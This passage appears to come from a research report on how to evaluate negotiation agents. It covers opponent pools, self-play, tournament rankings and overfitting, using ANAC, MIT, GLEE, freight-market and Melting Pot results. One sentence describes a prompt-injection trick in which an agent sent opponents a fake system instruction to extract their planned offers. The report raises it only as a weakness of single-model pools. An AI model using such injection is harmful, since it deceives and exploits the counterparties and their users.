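|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded (H) | 0.576 | 0.706 | 0.913 | 0.732 | 0.783 | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Gahboninho (G) | 0.574 | 0.713 | 0.912 | 0.744 | 0.824 | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.687 |
| IAMhaggler2011 (I) | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.776 | 0.725 | 0.693 | 0.710 | 0.718 | 0.714 |
| AgentK2 (K) | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.740 | 0.635 | 0.793 | 0.549 |
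| TheNegotiator (T) | 0.651 | 0.656 | 0.793 | 0.729 | 0.688 | 0.661 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| BRAMAgent (B) | 0.621 | 0.563 | 0.850 | 0.696 | 0.749 | 0.615 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Nice Tit-For-Tat (N) | 0.642 | 0.716 | 0.836 | 0.683 | 0.662 | 0.629 | 0.634 | 0.578 |
| ValueModelAgent (V) | 0.609 | 0.619 | 0.733 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.550 | 0.593 |

When HardHeaded met Gahboninho, for example, HardHeaded averaged 0.706 and Gahboninho 0.574. The diagonal shows self-play, which the researchers added for their analysis and which did not count in the competition.

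HardHeaded won with an average of 0.749, just ahead of Gahboninho with 0.740, but calculations from the matrix show that this result depended on the pool of opponents. Against the six opponents that both agents faced, Gahboninho averaged slightly more (0.767 compared with 0.756), so HardHeaded won because of the direct encounters between the two. If three copies of TheNegotiator had taken part instead of one, Gahboninho would have won by 0.758 to 0.756.

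HardHeaded scored higher than its opponent in all seven pairings. But it earned the highest score of any agent against only one finalist, IAMhaggler2011, and its score there was only 0.001 above Gahboninho's. Baarslag and colleagues write that HardHeaded achieves the highest score against any other strategy, which the matrix supports only if it means that HardHeaded outscored each opponent it faced.

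IAMhaggler2011 had the opposite record. It got less than its opponent in all seven pairings and still came third, because its own utility was respectable each time. If ANAC had ranked the finalists by pairings won, IAMhaggler2011 would have come last. Baarslag and colleagues argue against ranking by wins because it would encourage agents to hurt their opponents even when doing so lowers their own utility, for instance by delaying a deal that loses value over time. The same objection applies to an LLM leaderboard based on win rates.

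### Other rankings from the same matrix

The table below gives averages calculated from the published matrix, with the agents in the order of the final. Only the last column includes self-play. (Some sums are off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

| Agent | Own utility | Opponents' utility | Joint utility | Own utility including self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.609 | 1.358 | 0.727 |
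| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.647 | 1.386 | 0.736 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.842 | 1.529 | 0.698 |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 0.703 | 1.384 | 0.685 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.723 | 1.403 | 0.681 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.658 | 1.338 | 0.672 |
| Nice Tit-For-Tat | 0.678 | 0.694 | 1.372 | 0.673 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.635 | 1.252 | 0.614 |

If the tournament had counted self-play, Gahboninho would have won instead of HardHeaded, because two HardHeaded agents earned only 0.576 each when they negotiated with each other. In the Energy scenario, the two HardHeaded agents never reached a deal.

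IAMhaggler2011 comes first on joint utility by a wide margin, and HardHeaded drops to sixth. IAMhaggler2011's lead doesn't seem to come simply from giving in to its opponents, who averaged 0.842, because it also had the best result in self-play (0.776 for each side), where it faced no tougher opponent. Speed is probably part of the explanation, since it did best in the scenarios where deals lost value fastest.

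These rankings suit different purposes. Someone who wants an agent to bargain with strangers on their behalf would look at the first column. A company that runs a marketplace and supplies everyone's agent would care about joint utility and self-play, so HardHeaded would be a poor choice.

### Why the winner changed between rounds

Gahboninho had won the qualifying round easily, with 0.756 to HardHeaded's 0.708. ValueModelAgent came third in that round and last in the final.

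Baarslag and colleagues give three possible reasons for the change of winner. The final used fewer scenarios, which may have suited HardHeaded better. The pool was smaller and more competitive, because the ten weakest agents had been eliminated. The teams may also have modified their agents in the two weeks between the rounds. Baarslag and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Gahboninho had scored highly against the weaker agents.

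That is plausible, but the published results can't confirm it because the scenarios, the pool and possibly the agents all changed at once. For ValueModelAgent, the scenarios look like a better explanation, because a quarter of the final's scenarios were Nice or Die and Energy, the two that badly pulled down its average.

An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by freezing the agents and changing one thing at a time. Running the eight finalists on the qualifying scenarios would show the effect of the smaller pool, and running all 18 agents on the final scenarios would show the effect of the scenarios.

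### Which agents would people switch to?

A tournament has a winner even if everyone would regret copying it. Empirical game theory uses the measured payoffs to work out which strategies people would have reason to switch to. For two-party negotiations, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with any pair of strategies, including two copies of the same one.
2. Find the switch by one side that would raise its own utility the most, counting only statistically significant gains.
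3. Make that switch and repeat.

If neither side can gain by switching, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In the 2011 matrix, no pair is. Every starting point leads instead to the same cycle of three pairs:

| Current pair | Best switch | Utility of the side that switches |
|---|---|---|
| Gahboninho and Nice Tit-For-Tat | Gahboninho → AgentK2 | 0.728 → 0.793 |
| AgentK2 and Nice Tit-For-Tat | Nice Tit-For-Tat → Gahboninho | 0.683 → 0.744 |
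| AgentK2 and Gahboninho | AgentK2 → Nice Tit-For-Tat | 0.633 → 0.716 |

The last switch leads back to the first pair, which completes a cycle. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium or a cycle is the set of starting points that lead to it, and this cycle's basin contains all 36 possible pairs.

HardHeaded won the competition but isn't in the cycle. Suppose both sides start with it, earning 0.576 each. One side can raise its score to 0.651 by switching to TheNegotiator. The other can then improve from 0.783 to 0.824 by switching to Gahboninho. The first side now does better with Nice Tit-For-Tat (0.716) than with TheNegotiator (0.656). At this point they have entered the cycle, and neither side has a reason to go back to HardHeaded.

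Some of these incentives to switch are tiny. Two Gahboninho agents would be in equilibrium except that switching to Nice Tit-For-Tat raises an agent's score against Gahboninho from 0.713 to 0.716. A difference can be statistically significant and still be too small to motivate a switch.

A competition score is an average over several opponents, which the two-party analysis doesn't take into account. Baarslag and colleagues therefore also considered tournaments with eight places, where several agents can use the same strategy. This required no new negotiations, because the 64 numbers in the matrix determine every agent's score in all 6,435 possible line-ups.

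With only the top three strategies available, there were two equilibria. 92% of the line-ups led to one with eight Gahboninho agents, and the remaining 8% led to one with six HardHeaded agents and two IAMhaggler2011 agents.

With all eight strategies available, 37% of the line-ups led to an equilibrium of seven Gahboninho agents and one Nice Tit-For-Tat. The other 63% led to a cycle of line-ups, and HardHeaded agents scored highest in each one. HardHeaded is therefore a good choice as long as enough of the others adapt to it. The clearest example is the Energy scenario, where the only equilibrium had seven Gahboninho agents and one HardHeaded agent. The HardHeaded agent scored highest, but a second one would have earned less than the Gahboninho agent it replaced.

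The results also depended on the scenario. In Grocery, where most deals are wasteful and agents have to search for a good one, 54% of the line-ups led to an equilibrium in which all eight agents were copies of IAMhaggler2011.

The method covers only the strategies in the matrix, so a new agent could upset any of these equilibria. Its basin sizes also assume that every strategy is equally likely at the start, which is rarely true of real products. But the idea that people copy whatever works fits LLM agents better than it fitted ANAC's agents. In 2011 a team would have had to replace its own program with a rival's, whereas many users of an LLM agent can change the model in a menu.

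### Self-play when many people use the same model

The ANAC organisers left self-play out of the ranking because they thought it might introduce some bias. That was reasonable for a contest with only one copy of each program, but a popular LLM will often be on both sides of a negotiation. If a third of all users choose the same model and users are paired at random, someone using that model will face another copy of it in about a third of their negotiations.

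The 2011 matrix shows how quickly this can matter. Let p be the share of an agent's negotiations that are with its own copies. Its expected utility is then

(1 − p) × average against other agents + p × average in self-play

| Share of negotiations with copies | HardHeaded | Gahboninho | IAMhaggler2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| 20% | 0.714 | 0.734 | 0.704 |
| 50% | 0.662 | 0.726 | 0.731 |
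| 100% | 0.576 | 0.713 | 0.776 |

HardHeaded is the best of the three only if fewer than about 6% of its negotiations are with copies of itself. Gahboninho is best between about 6% and 46%, and IAMhaggler2011 is best above that. So even an entirely selfish user should prefer a more accommodating agent once enough other people have chosen the same one.

Self-play is also easy to interpret. When an agent plays both roles against itself, its average utility is half the joint utility. If it scores low, it must be missing deals, delaying them or agreeing to wasteful ones, since there is no better bargainer to take advantage of it. For the same reason, self-play can't show how the agent would treat a weaker opponent.

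*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs both in self-play and against other models. In a job negotiation with several issues, two copies of GPT-5 achieved on average 96% of the maximum joint gain. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75%, both significantly less than the 87% that pairs of business students achieved. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 was among the leading models when different models bargained over several issues. This resembles HardHeaded's record, although the comparison is loose because the researchers used different scenarios for the two tests.

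A poor result in self-play may be fixable. Zhu and colleagues also gave the models extra modules that tracked the other side's likely preferences and planned each round. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's result to 90%, and no model remained significantly worse than the students.

Two LLM agents running on the same model still differ, because their users give them different instructions. An evaluator should therefore vary the prompts in self-play too, for example by pairing a model given firm instructions with the same model given a plain prompt.

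### A tournament of prompts

In early 2025, MIT-led researchers ran a negotiation tournament in which the agents differed only in their prompts. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that people from over 40 countries took part and that the agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Each participant wrote instructions for a negotiator. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and a standard introduction told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely on the participant's advice.

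In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met each of the 196 others in both roles in each task, so no agent could win by drawing easy opponents. Each task therefore took 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations.

The organisers scored four things:

- Value claimed, meaning what the agent got for itself.
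- Value created, meaning the joint result in the two contract tasks.
- Subjective value, based on a questionnaire about how fair and satisfying the negotiation was for the other side, which an AI agent filled in.
- Efficiency, meaning how few messages the agents needed.

The questionnaire is the least certain of these. In a check on 228 negotiations with human participants, the answers an AI gave on a person's behalf correlated at 0.58 with the person's own. That is good enough for comparing large groups of agents but not for judging a single negotiation.

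The prompts made a big difference. In the chair task, the agents' deal rates ranged from 40% to 86%, and in the rental task their average points ranged from 1,378 to 2,460. In Anthropic's Project Deal, however, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The two studies used different models, and the MIT participants wrote their prompts specifically to win, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

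Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 separately for warmth (being friendly and showing empathy) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). Warmer agents tended to do better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value.

MIT Sloan gives the example of an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. It claimed little value because other agents walked away. Another example, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all, but also to use everything it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at closing deals and at claiming and creating value, and the other side rated it well.

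This can be reconciled with ANAC's finding that niceness doesn't pay, because the MIT researchers measured the tone of the instructions, while niceness in ANAC meant making concessions. An agent like Therapist 2.0 can write kindly and still concede very little. The opponents also differed. Most of HardHeaded's rivals eventually adapted to its demands, whereas a ruthless agent in the MIT tournament often ended up with no deal.

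The evidence for warmth has two weaknesses. Participants chose how warm to make their prompts, so the warmer prompts may also have been better in other ways. Every opponent also ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the result may partly reflect how that model responds to friendly messages. A stronger test would give several models the same sequence of offers, worded warmly in some negotiations and coldly in others.

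Using only one model also makes a pool vulnerable to tricks. One successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent opponents a fake system instruction that got them to list their planned offers. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on most of the others, so such an agent can rank highly without being good at bargaining.

The pool of agents also changed in response to the competition. After the preliminary round, participants saw how their agents had done compared with others. The 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average, although warmer agents tended to get better results. Agents that people tune against each other may therefore become tougher even when it doesn't help them.

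### Open competitions and ratings

The GLEE competition of August 2026 had no fixed pool of opponents. ACL's call for participation, *GLEE Competition* (2026), invited people to run their agents live against other agents and human players, or to play the games themselves through a web page. There were three kinds of game: bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. The competition was part of a workshop at NeurIPS 2026 and offered $6,000 in prizes. It grew out of a framework for studying whether LLMs behave rationally and reach efficient and fair outcomes, which *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) introduced.

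A live competition is closer to real use than a closed round robin because nobody controls which agents enter. But this also makes the scores harder to compare, since an agent that enters in the last week may face stronger opponents than one that played in the first. The organisers' leaderboard page, GLEE Competition (2026), partly addresses this by listing their own benchmark LLMs at their rating positions, without a rank or a prize. If these models stay the same throughout, they give later agents a fixed point of comparison.

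The leaderboard ranks each account by its highest-rated agent. This favors people who enter several agents, because the highest of ten noisy ratings is likely to be higher than a single rating, even if all the agents are equally good. For a scientific comparison, each team should name one agent in advance.

When agents haven't all faced the same opponents, evaluators can estimate a skill rating that allows for who met whom. Zhu and colleagues do this with the share of the joint gain that each side gets:

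expected share = logistic(own skill − opponent's skill + first-speaker effect + role effect)

The logistic function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If an agent's skill is 0.5 higher than its opponent's and the other effects are zero, its expected share is 62%. The role effect corrects for scenarios that favour one side, so a model doesn't gain from playing the easier role more often.

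A rating like this is a useful summary, but it treats skill as a single number. If skill were a single number, the same agent would be the best choice against every opponent. In the 2011 matrix, which measures utility instead of shares, six different agents were the best choice against at least one of the eight finalists: Gahboninho, IAMhaggler2011, Nice Tit-For-Tat, TheNegotiator, HardHeaded and AgentK2. An evaluator who publishes ratings should also publish the payoff matrix.

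### Changing the pool on purpose

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* varied the pool systematically in a simulated freight market. The same nine types of program represented both shippers, who need goods moved, and carriers. Each shipper bargained over price with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers according to the agreed prices, so an agent could reach a deal and still lose it to a rival with a better offer.

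The researchers made one side scarce by removing two of its nine types. They repeated this for all 36 pairs, so that no type benefited from the absence of a particular rival.

No type came first in every condition and role. One program had learned to negotiate by reinforcement learning, in negotiations without rivals. As a carrier, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce, the rate at which it found a partner fell from 62% to 16%. A test against single opponents would have missed this weakness. A payoff matrix like ANAC's can't show it either, because one agent's result depends on what its rivals agree with the same partner. In such markets, the evaluator has to run each mix of agents.

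The same study tested nine LLMs. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, the LLMs did significantly worse in 32 and won none. This is weak evidence about LLMs in general, because the models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran on a single workstation. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a partner only 2.5% of the time because its replies took longer than the 90-second limit.

### How to put a pool together

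The following procedure would avoid most of these problems:

1. Estimate whom the agent will meet in use. A shopping assistant may mostly face a few popular LLMs, while a purchasing agent may also face hand-written programs. If the proportions are unknown, plan to calculate the results for several different mixes.

2. Choose opponents that behave differently from each other. A good selection includes simple baselines, MiCRO, some ANAC agents with different strategies, LLMs from several companies, and one LLM with both a tough and a warm prompt. Add a copy of the agent being tested, and keep a few other opponents away from the developers until the final test.

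3. Remove agents that don't work, but keep some that bargain badly. Zhu and colleagues began with 326 models and ended up with 13, after checking among other things that each could walk away when no worthwhile deal existed. This makes for a reliable leaderboard, but it also removes the gullible opponents that would show whether an agent takes advantage of them.

4. Group near-duplicates. If two versions of a model have almost the same rows and columns in the payoff matrix, give them half the weight each. Otherwise a company with many similar models can influence the ranking just as three copies of TheNegotiator would have done in 2011.

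5. If the pool is too large for a full round robin, separate the agents to be compared from those that serve only as opponents. Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, compared their own agent with 15 top ANAC agents, using a pool of 63 ANAC agents as opponents. They skipped any negotiation that didn't involve at least one of the 16 compared agents. In two-party bargaining, this scheme would reduce the number of pairings from 2,016 to 888, and every compared agent would still meet every opponent.

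6. Run each pairing in both roles, including self-play.

7. Recalculate the ranking for each mix from the first step, and again with each opponent left out. If the winner changes, report which agent is best under which conditions. In the study by Stern and colleagues, for example, 48 of the 63 opponents were not among the top agents. Their own agent achieved the highest joint utility in six of seven scenarios, but a recalculation with only the top 15 as opponents would show whether it also does so in stronger company.

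## Detecting overfitting to known opponents and conditions

An agent can do well even against a carefully chosen pool of opponents because its developers tuned it to that pool. An agent overfits when it does well against the opponents or in the conditions used in development but badly in new ones. The term comes from machine learning, but a hand-written agent can also overfit if its author keeps adjusting the code until it beats a particular set of rivals.

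### What an agent can be fitted to

| Fitted to | How it shows | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Particular opponents | The agent does worse against new opponents in familiar scenarios | Keep the scenarios and replace the opponents |
| Particular scenarios | The agent does worse in new scenarios against familiar opponents | Keep the opponents and replace the scenarios |
| A market condition | The agent does worse when rivals or partners become scarce or plentiful | Keep both and change how many agents are on each side |

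Each test changes one thing at a time, unlike the move from the qualifying round to the final in ANAC 2011.

An agent may score lower against new opponents because it was overfitted to the old ones or because the new ones are tougher. Comparing it with a baseline that nobody tuned, such as MiCRO, can separate the two explanations. Suppose the agent averages 0.75 against the development opponents and 0.60 against new ones. If MiCRO drops from 0.65 to 0.50, the agent is still 0.10 ahead and the new opponents are harder. If MiCRO stays at 0.65, the agent has gone from 0.10 ahead to 0.05 behind, and overfitting is the more likely explanation.

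### Learned negotiators

Agents trained by reinforcement learning may well overfit, because they improve by trial and error against whatever opponents the trainer supplies. In *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network that can negotiate over any number of issues, whereas some earlier networks worked only for the scenario they had been trained on.

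The network trained against four simple opponents in randomly generated scenarios with 200 to 1,000 possible deals. The opponents were Boulware, a conceder, a linear conceder, and an agent that makes random offers and accepts anything worth more than 0.6. The network then did well against all four in new scenarios, which is good evidence that it had not overfitted to particular scenarios. However, the new scenarios came from the same generator and were no larger or more complicated than those used in training.

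Renting and colleagues then added the agents from the 2022 ANAC to the pool and trained the network again. Its results fell sharply, even against the four simple opponents. The network had practised with all of these opponents, so the experiment didn't test for overfitting to the simple ones. The problem was closer to underfitting, because the network failed to learn one policy that suited such a varied pool.

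Renting and colleagues suggest that the network had too little information to adapt to different opponents. Its inputs were only the latest offers, how often each side had proposed each option, and the time left. They also note that competition agents often play a game of chicken, where each side holds out in the hope that the other gives in first. A learner has to make a long series of pointless offers before it can learn that waiting gets a better result. The researchers could have tested for overfitting by running the first network, which was trained only on simple opponents, against the 2022 agents without retraining it.

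An earlier agent came closer to passing such a test. In *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies*, Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai (2021) trained separate strategies against different simple opponents. During a negotiation, a classifier identifies which of these opponents the current one most resembles, and the agent switches to the matching strategy. Its average utility was 25% higher than that of the best of seven "ANAC winning agents", although only three of the seven had won (Atlas3 in 2015, Caduceus in 2016 and PonPoko in 2017) and the others had placed second or third.

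Strictly speaking, the training and test opponents didn't overlap. The final strategies came from training against Boulware and a simple tit-for-tat agent, and the classifier had also learned to recognise a random agent. But the researchers also considered adding strategies trained against agents from the group of seven, which their selection procedure rejected because they didn't improve the results enough. The researchers therefore used the seven to help decide when the agent was finished, so the seven were validation opponents and not a fully independent test.

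The training and test scenarios also overlapped, since all the training took place in Camera, one of the 18 test scenarios. Reporting the average for the other 17 would have solved this.

The comparison may also have favoured the new agent, because the averages for the seven ANAC agents included self-play, while the new agent never played a copy of itself. Tough agents can do badly in self-play, as HardHeaded did in 2011, so this may account for part of the 25%.

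A larger test supports the claim that the agent generalised. It played against 47 agents from the GENIUS platform, including competitors from 2015 to 2017, and its average utility was higher than each of theirs. Of the 47 differences, 30 were statistically significant. Strategies learned from very simple opponents can evidently work against more sophisticated ones, at least when the agent can switch between strategies. But the tests left out discounting and reservation values, so they don't show whether the agent copes with time pressure or walks away when it should.

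### Beating last year's winner

A new agent may win a competition because it is better than earlier agents or because it happens to suit that year's field. Entering the previous year's winner again helps distinguish these explanations. In ANAC's supply chain league, the finalists beat the previous year's winner every year from 2020 until 2025, when, according to Aydoğan and colleagues, this pattern began to break down.

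In the simpler of the two tracks, the 2024 winner, CautiousOneShotAgent, scored 1.0915. This was only about 0.2% more than the three new agents that tied for first place, so progress seems to have stalled rather than reversed. In the other track, the 2024 winner scored 0.992, and only one new agent, AS0, scored higher, at 1.009.

The winners of both tracks relied on rules of thumb about supply chains instead of complex opponent models, as they had the year before. AS0, for example, sets its lowest price at the sum of its expected manufacturing and storage costs, so every contract should contribute to profit. Because this rule depends on the agent's own costs, not the partner, it is unlikely to overfit to particular opponents, though it could still be fitted to the league's cost structure.

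Beating last year's winner is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because the winner's code is public and teams can tune their agents against it. A stronger test would have the new agents and several past winners negotiate with opponents that none of them had faced before.

LLM evaluators can use the same method by keeping an old model in every new test. They should choose a model whose weights they can store, because companies withdraw or update the models they host.

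### A freight market under three conditions

The freight-market tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* provides the clearest example of fitting to a market condition. Each shipper and carrier had 12 turns to agree on a price, and neither could take back a concession. Carriers could ask for at most 7.5% more than the route's reference price. The matching procedure then favoured the cheapest carriers and the highest-paying shippers, and an agent left without a partner scored zero.

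Besides the two conditions in which one side was scarce, the researchers ran a balanced condition with all nine programs on both sides. The table shows how often each program found a partner as a carrier, followed by its average margin in dollars (the price minus the reference price).

| Program | How it chooses its offers | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Follows a fixed schedule of shrinking concessions | 93% / −45.8 | 93% / −18.5 | 94% / −62.1 |
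| RV | Like R, but concedes faster if its other negotiations look unpromising | 92% / −21.8 | 93% / 0.2 | 89% / −40.4 |
| IS | Samples guesses about the other side's limit | 69% / 71.4 | 82% / 115.2 | 23% / 30.6 |
| OPT | Calculates the offer with the highest expected value | 79% / 79.8 | 87% / 78.7 | 76% / 75.4 |
| OPT2 | Like OPT, but also fits a trend to the other side's offers | 80% / 83.5 | 91% / 113.8 | 69% / 64.4 |
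| ML | Imitates OPT2's offers | 89% / 46.4 | 94% / 61.4 | 86% / 59.9 |
| ML2 | Like ML, but also learned when to accept | 79% / 98.5 | 84% / 111.9 | 62% / 65.1 |
| RL | Reinforcement learning without rivals | 62% / 90.4 | 84% / 142.0 | 16% / 40.8 |
| RL2 | Reinforcement learning with one or two rivals | 92% / 28.7 | 93% / 35.5 | 92% / 36.4 |

In the balanced market, ML2, RL, OPT2 and OPT had the highest margins, with no statistically significant differences between them. R and RV nearly always found a partner, but only by charging less than the reference price on average.

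RL had trained by bargaining with one partner at a time, and its reward depended only on closing a deal at a good price. In the tournament, unlike in training, a shipper could agree on a price with RL and then go to a cheaper carrier. RL's match rate collapsed when shippers were scarce. Unfamiliar opponents don't explain the collapse, because RL had trained with R, RV, IS, OPT and OPT2, all of which also took part in the tournament.

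IS, which involves no training, fell similarly, from 69% to 23%. Its design is based only on the other side's limit and doesn't account for rival carriers. A hand-written strategy can therefore depend on a market condition as much as a learned one can.

RL's failure was less severe than its match rate suggests. When shippers were scarce, RL's average margin was $40.8, slightly higher than RL2's $36.4, even though RL2 found a partner 92% of the time. But some of RL's profit may have come from a badly flawed opponent. RL's margin per match works out at about 20% of the reference price, although no carrier could ask for more than 7.5%, so RL must have accepted offers higher than any it could have asked for. Those offers most likely came from RL2, which overpaid when it played a shipper.

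RL2 was meant to fix RL's weakness by competing with rivals in training and losing points if a partner chose one of them instead. As a shipper in the balanced market, however, it earned an average of $788, while the other eight programs earned between $1,039 and $1,125. It did significantly worse than all eight both in that market and when shippers were scarce.

The researchers traced this to a difference between training and deployment. One of RL2's inputs describes how its other negotiations are going. In training, RL2 had only one negotiation at a time, so this input always had the same neutral value. In the tournament it had up to nine at once, but the code kept the input neutral because the network had not been trained on any other value. RL2's offers therefore couldn't reflect whether it had many good alternatives or none. In one round the researchers examined, its opening offer was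 about 94% of the most it could pay, and the other side accepted immediately.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers have not yet retrained RL2 with a working input to confirm it. It is also unclear whether training with rivals kept RL2's match rate high, because R and RV had similar rates without any training, and RL2's prices as a carrier were also low.

An LLM agent could fail in the same way. If its developers write and test the prompt in single conversations, the agent may never learn about the other offers its user has received. Evaluators should check that the agent gets the same information in the test as it will in use.

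The market's prices are synthetic, and the researchers work for a company that develops freight-brokering technology. They published the code and logs, so others can repeat the tournament or add their own agents.

### LLMs in the freight market

The nine LLMs lost 32 of their 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, OPT2 and ML2, and won none. All nine were small open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, far less capable than frontier models. Each played 40 negotiation days as a shipper and 40 as a carrier, with R, OPT2 and ML2 as rivals.

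Against R, the weakest program, the LLMs had 10 losses, 4 wins and 4 inconclusive results. Two of the wins were misleading because R lost an average of $61 per day as a carrier, so an LLM could beat it by failing to find a partner and scoring zero. DeepSeek-R1 70B, which timed out on nearly every call, won this way.

Llama 3.3 70B did much better. As a shipper, it earned the highest average profit of any participant, $1,264 compared with $1,163 for R, though the difference was not statistically significant.

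The programs also had an advantage because ML2 had learned from OPT2's negotiations with the other hand-written programs, including at least three of the four designs that the LLMs bargained with. The LLMs had a single fixed prompt and no practice. A fairer comparison would use partners that were new to both the programs and the LLMs.

### Contests with unseen partners

Some contests test how agents cooperate with partners they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for this purpose. Participants can train their agents in a world, but the agents don't meet some of its other inhabitants until the test.

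The test has two modes. In visitor mode, the tested agents are in the minority. For example, one agent joins three strangers who already have their own way of running a kitchen, and has to help without getting in the way. In resident mode, the tested agents are in the majority. For example, one stranger joins three of them. For a negotiating LLM, visitor mode corresponds to a market where few other people use the same model, and resident mode to one where most do.

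Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe a competition held in 2023 with four worlds, including one where players share the work of cleaning a river and one where they compete for territory. It had three phases:

1. In development, teams could see the code of 22 test scenarios and submit agents twice a day.
2. In a ten-day practice phase, they received scores on 12 hidden scenarios and could still change their agents.
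3. In the final, each team chose up to three of its existing agents, which the organisers ran on 51 hidden scenarios.

Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best baseline. But the winning entry was a set of hand-written policies, one for each world, and the top two teams did very well in a few worlds and badly in others. High-scoring agents often left unfamiliar partners with little. In one video, two copies of an agent eliminated the only unfamiliar agent and then shared the territory.

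The hidden partners didn't prevent this because the worlds were known. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explicitly assumes that agents are familiar with the world, so a policy written for one world is within the rules. The score also counted only what the tested agents earned, so teams had no reason to help the other agents. Trivedi and colleagues add that the final scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones. The 12 practice scenarios were also part of the final 51, so teams had received feedback on almost a quarter of the final test beforehand.

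*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results using labels for the social skills that each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following conventions. It estimated how likely each agent was to have each skill and how well the agent did when a scenario required none. The top agents did better than the others mainly in scenarios that required no such skill, and some lower-ranked agents seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions. Some skills came up in only a few scenarios, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a high score in a cooperation contest can come from general competence.

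The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same approach to LLM agents and varied the situations as well as the partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents. All ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small and now old model, so teams could change only the code and prompts around it. The agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, chose a pub with friends and played games on a reality show.

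The final used 14 hidden scenarios with different times, places, partners and numbers of players. Some of the partners were the best agents from other teams, which helped keep the organisers' ideas about cooperation from determining every partner's behaviour. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline.

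Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final. Smith and colleagues think this may be a sign of overfitting, but the final also included some uncooperative partners, so it may have been harder. Comparing each agent's lead over the rational baseline in the two phases would help settle the question.

### When an LLM may have read the opponent's code

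For a classical agent, an opponent is held out if nobody used it to train or design the agent. For an LLM agent, the opponent must also be absent from the model's training data. The code of ANAC's agents is public, so a model may have been trained on an opponent's concession strategy even if the evaluator has never used that opponent.

This knowledge is useful only if the model recognises the opponent and the opponent has a weakness. A model that recognises Conceder Linear can beat it by waiting, but recognising MiCRO helps much less because MiCRO is hard to exploit. MiCRO therefore remains a useful test opponent even if descriptions of it are in every LLM's training data.

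An evaluator can measure the effect of knowing the opponent's identity by naming the opponent in half of the negotiations. If the model does better when given the name, it has useful information about the opponent that it wasn't fully using without the name. If the name makes no difference, the model may have no information about the opponent or may already have identified it. Asking the model afterwards to pick the opponent from a list would help to distinguish these cases.

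Evaluators can also test for overfitting by changing a public agent, for instance by making it concede early instead of late. A model that relies on its memory of the original agent should then lose more of its lead over a baseline than one that responds to the offers it receives.

An opponent is certain to be new to the LLM only if it is private and was written after the model's training data was collected. The evaluator should run the opponent's code locally and show the LLM only the opponent's offers and messages. If the LLM agent can use tools, it should not have access to the web or to the opponent's code.

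### Dividing the opponents into three sets

The safest approach is to divide the opponents before development begins:

| | Development | Validation | Sealed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of opponents | About half | About a fifth | The rest |
| Examples | Simple strategies, MiCRO, older ANAC agents, two LLMs | ANAC agents with different strategies, altered public agents, a third LLM | Newly written agents, an LLM the developers have not used, unpublished prompts |
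| What developers see | Code and full logs | Average scores only | Nothing until the agent is final |
| Number of runs | Unlimited | A fixed number, such as five | One |

Validation scores help developers choose between versions of an agent, but each choice fits the agent a little more closely to the validation opponents. Evaluators should therefore limit the number of validation runs and, unlike Melting Pot, leave these opponents out of the final result.

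Related agents should all go in either the development set or the sealed test set. Teams in the supply chain league can build on the published code of earlier entries, so a random split could put an agent in development and a near copy in the sealed test. Two versions of an LLM should be kept together for the same reason. New prompts for a familiar model are easy to write, but they test only whether the agent can handle new instructions, so the sealed set also needs at least one unfamiliar model.

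Evaluators should also keep separate sealed sets of scenarios and market conditions. They can then test the final agent with every combination of old and new opponents and scenarios. If the agent loses its lead over the baseline only against new opponents, it has probably overfitted to the old ones, whereas if it loses its lead only in new scenarios, overfitting to the old scenarios is more likely. An agent for use in a marketplace should also face at least one level of scarcity that its developers never tried.

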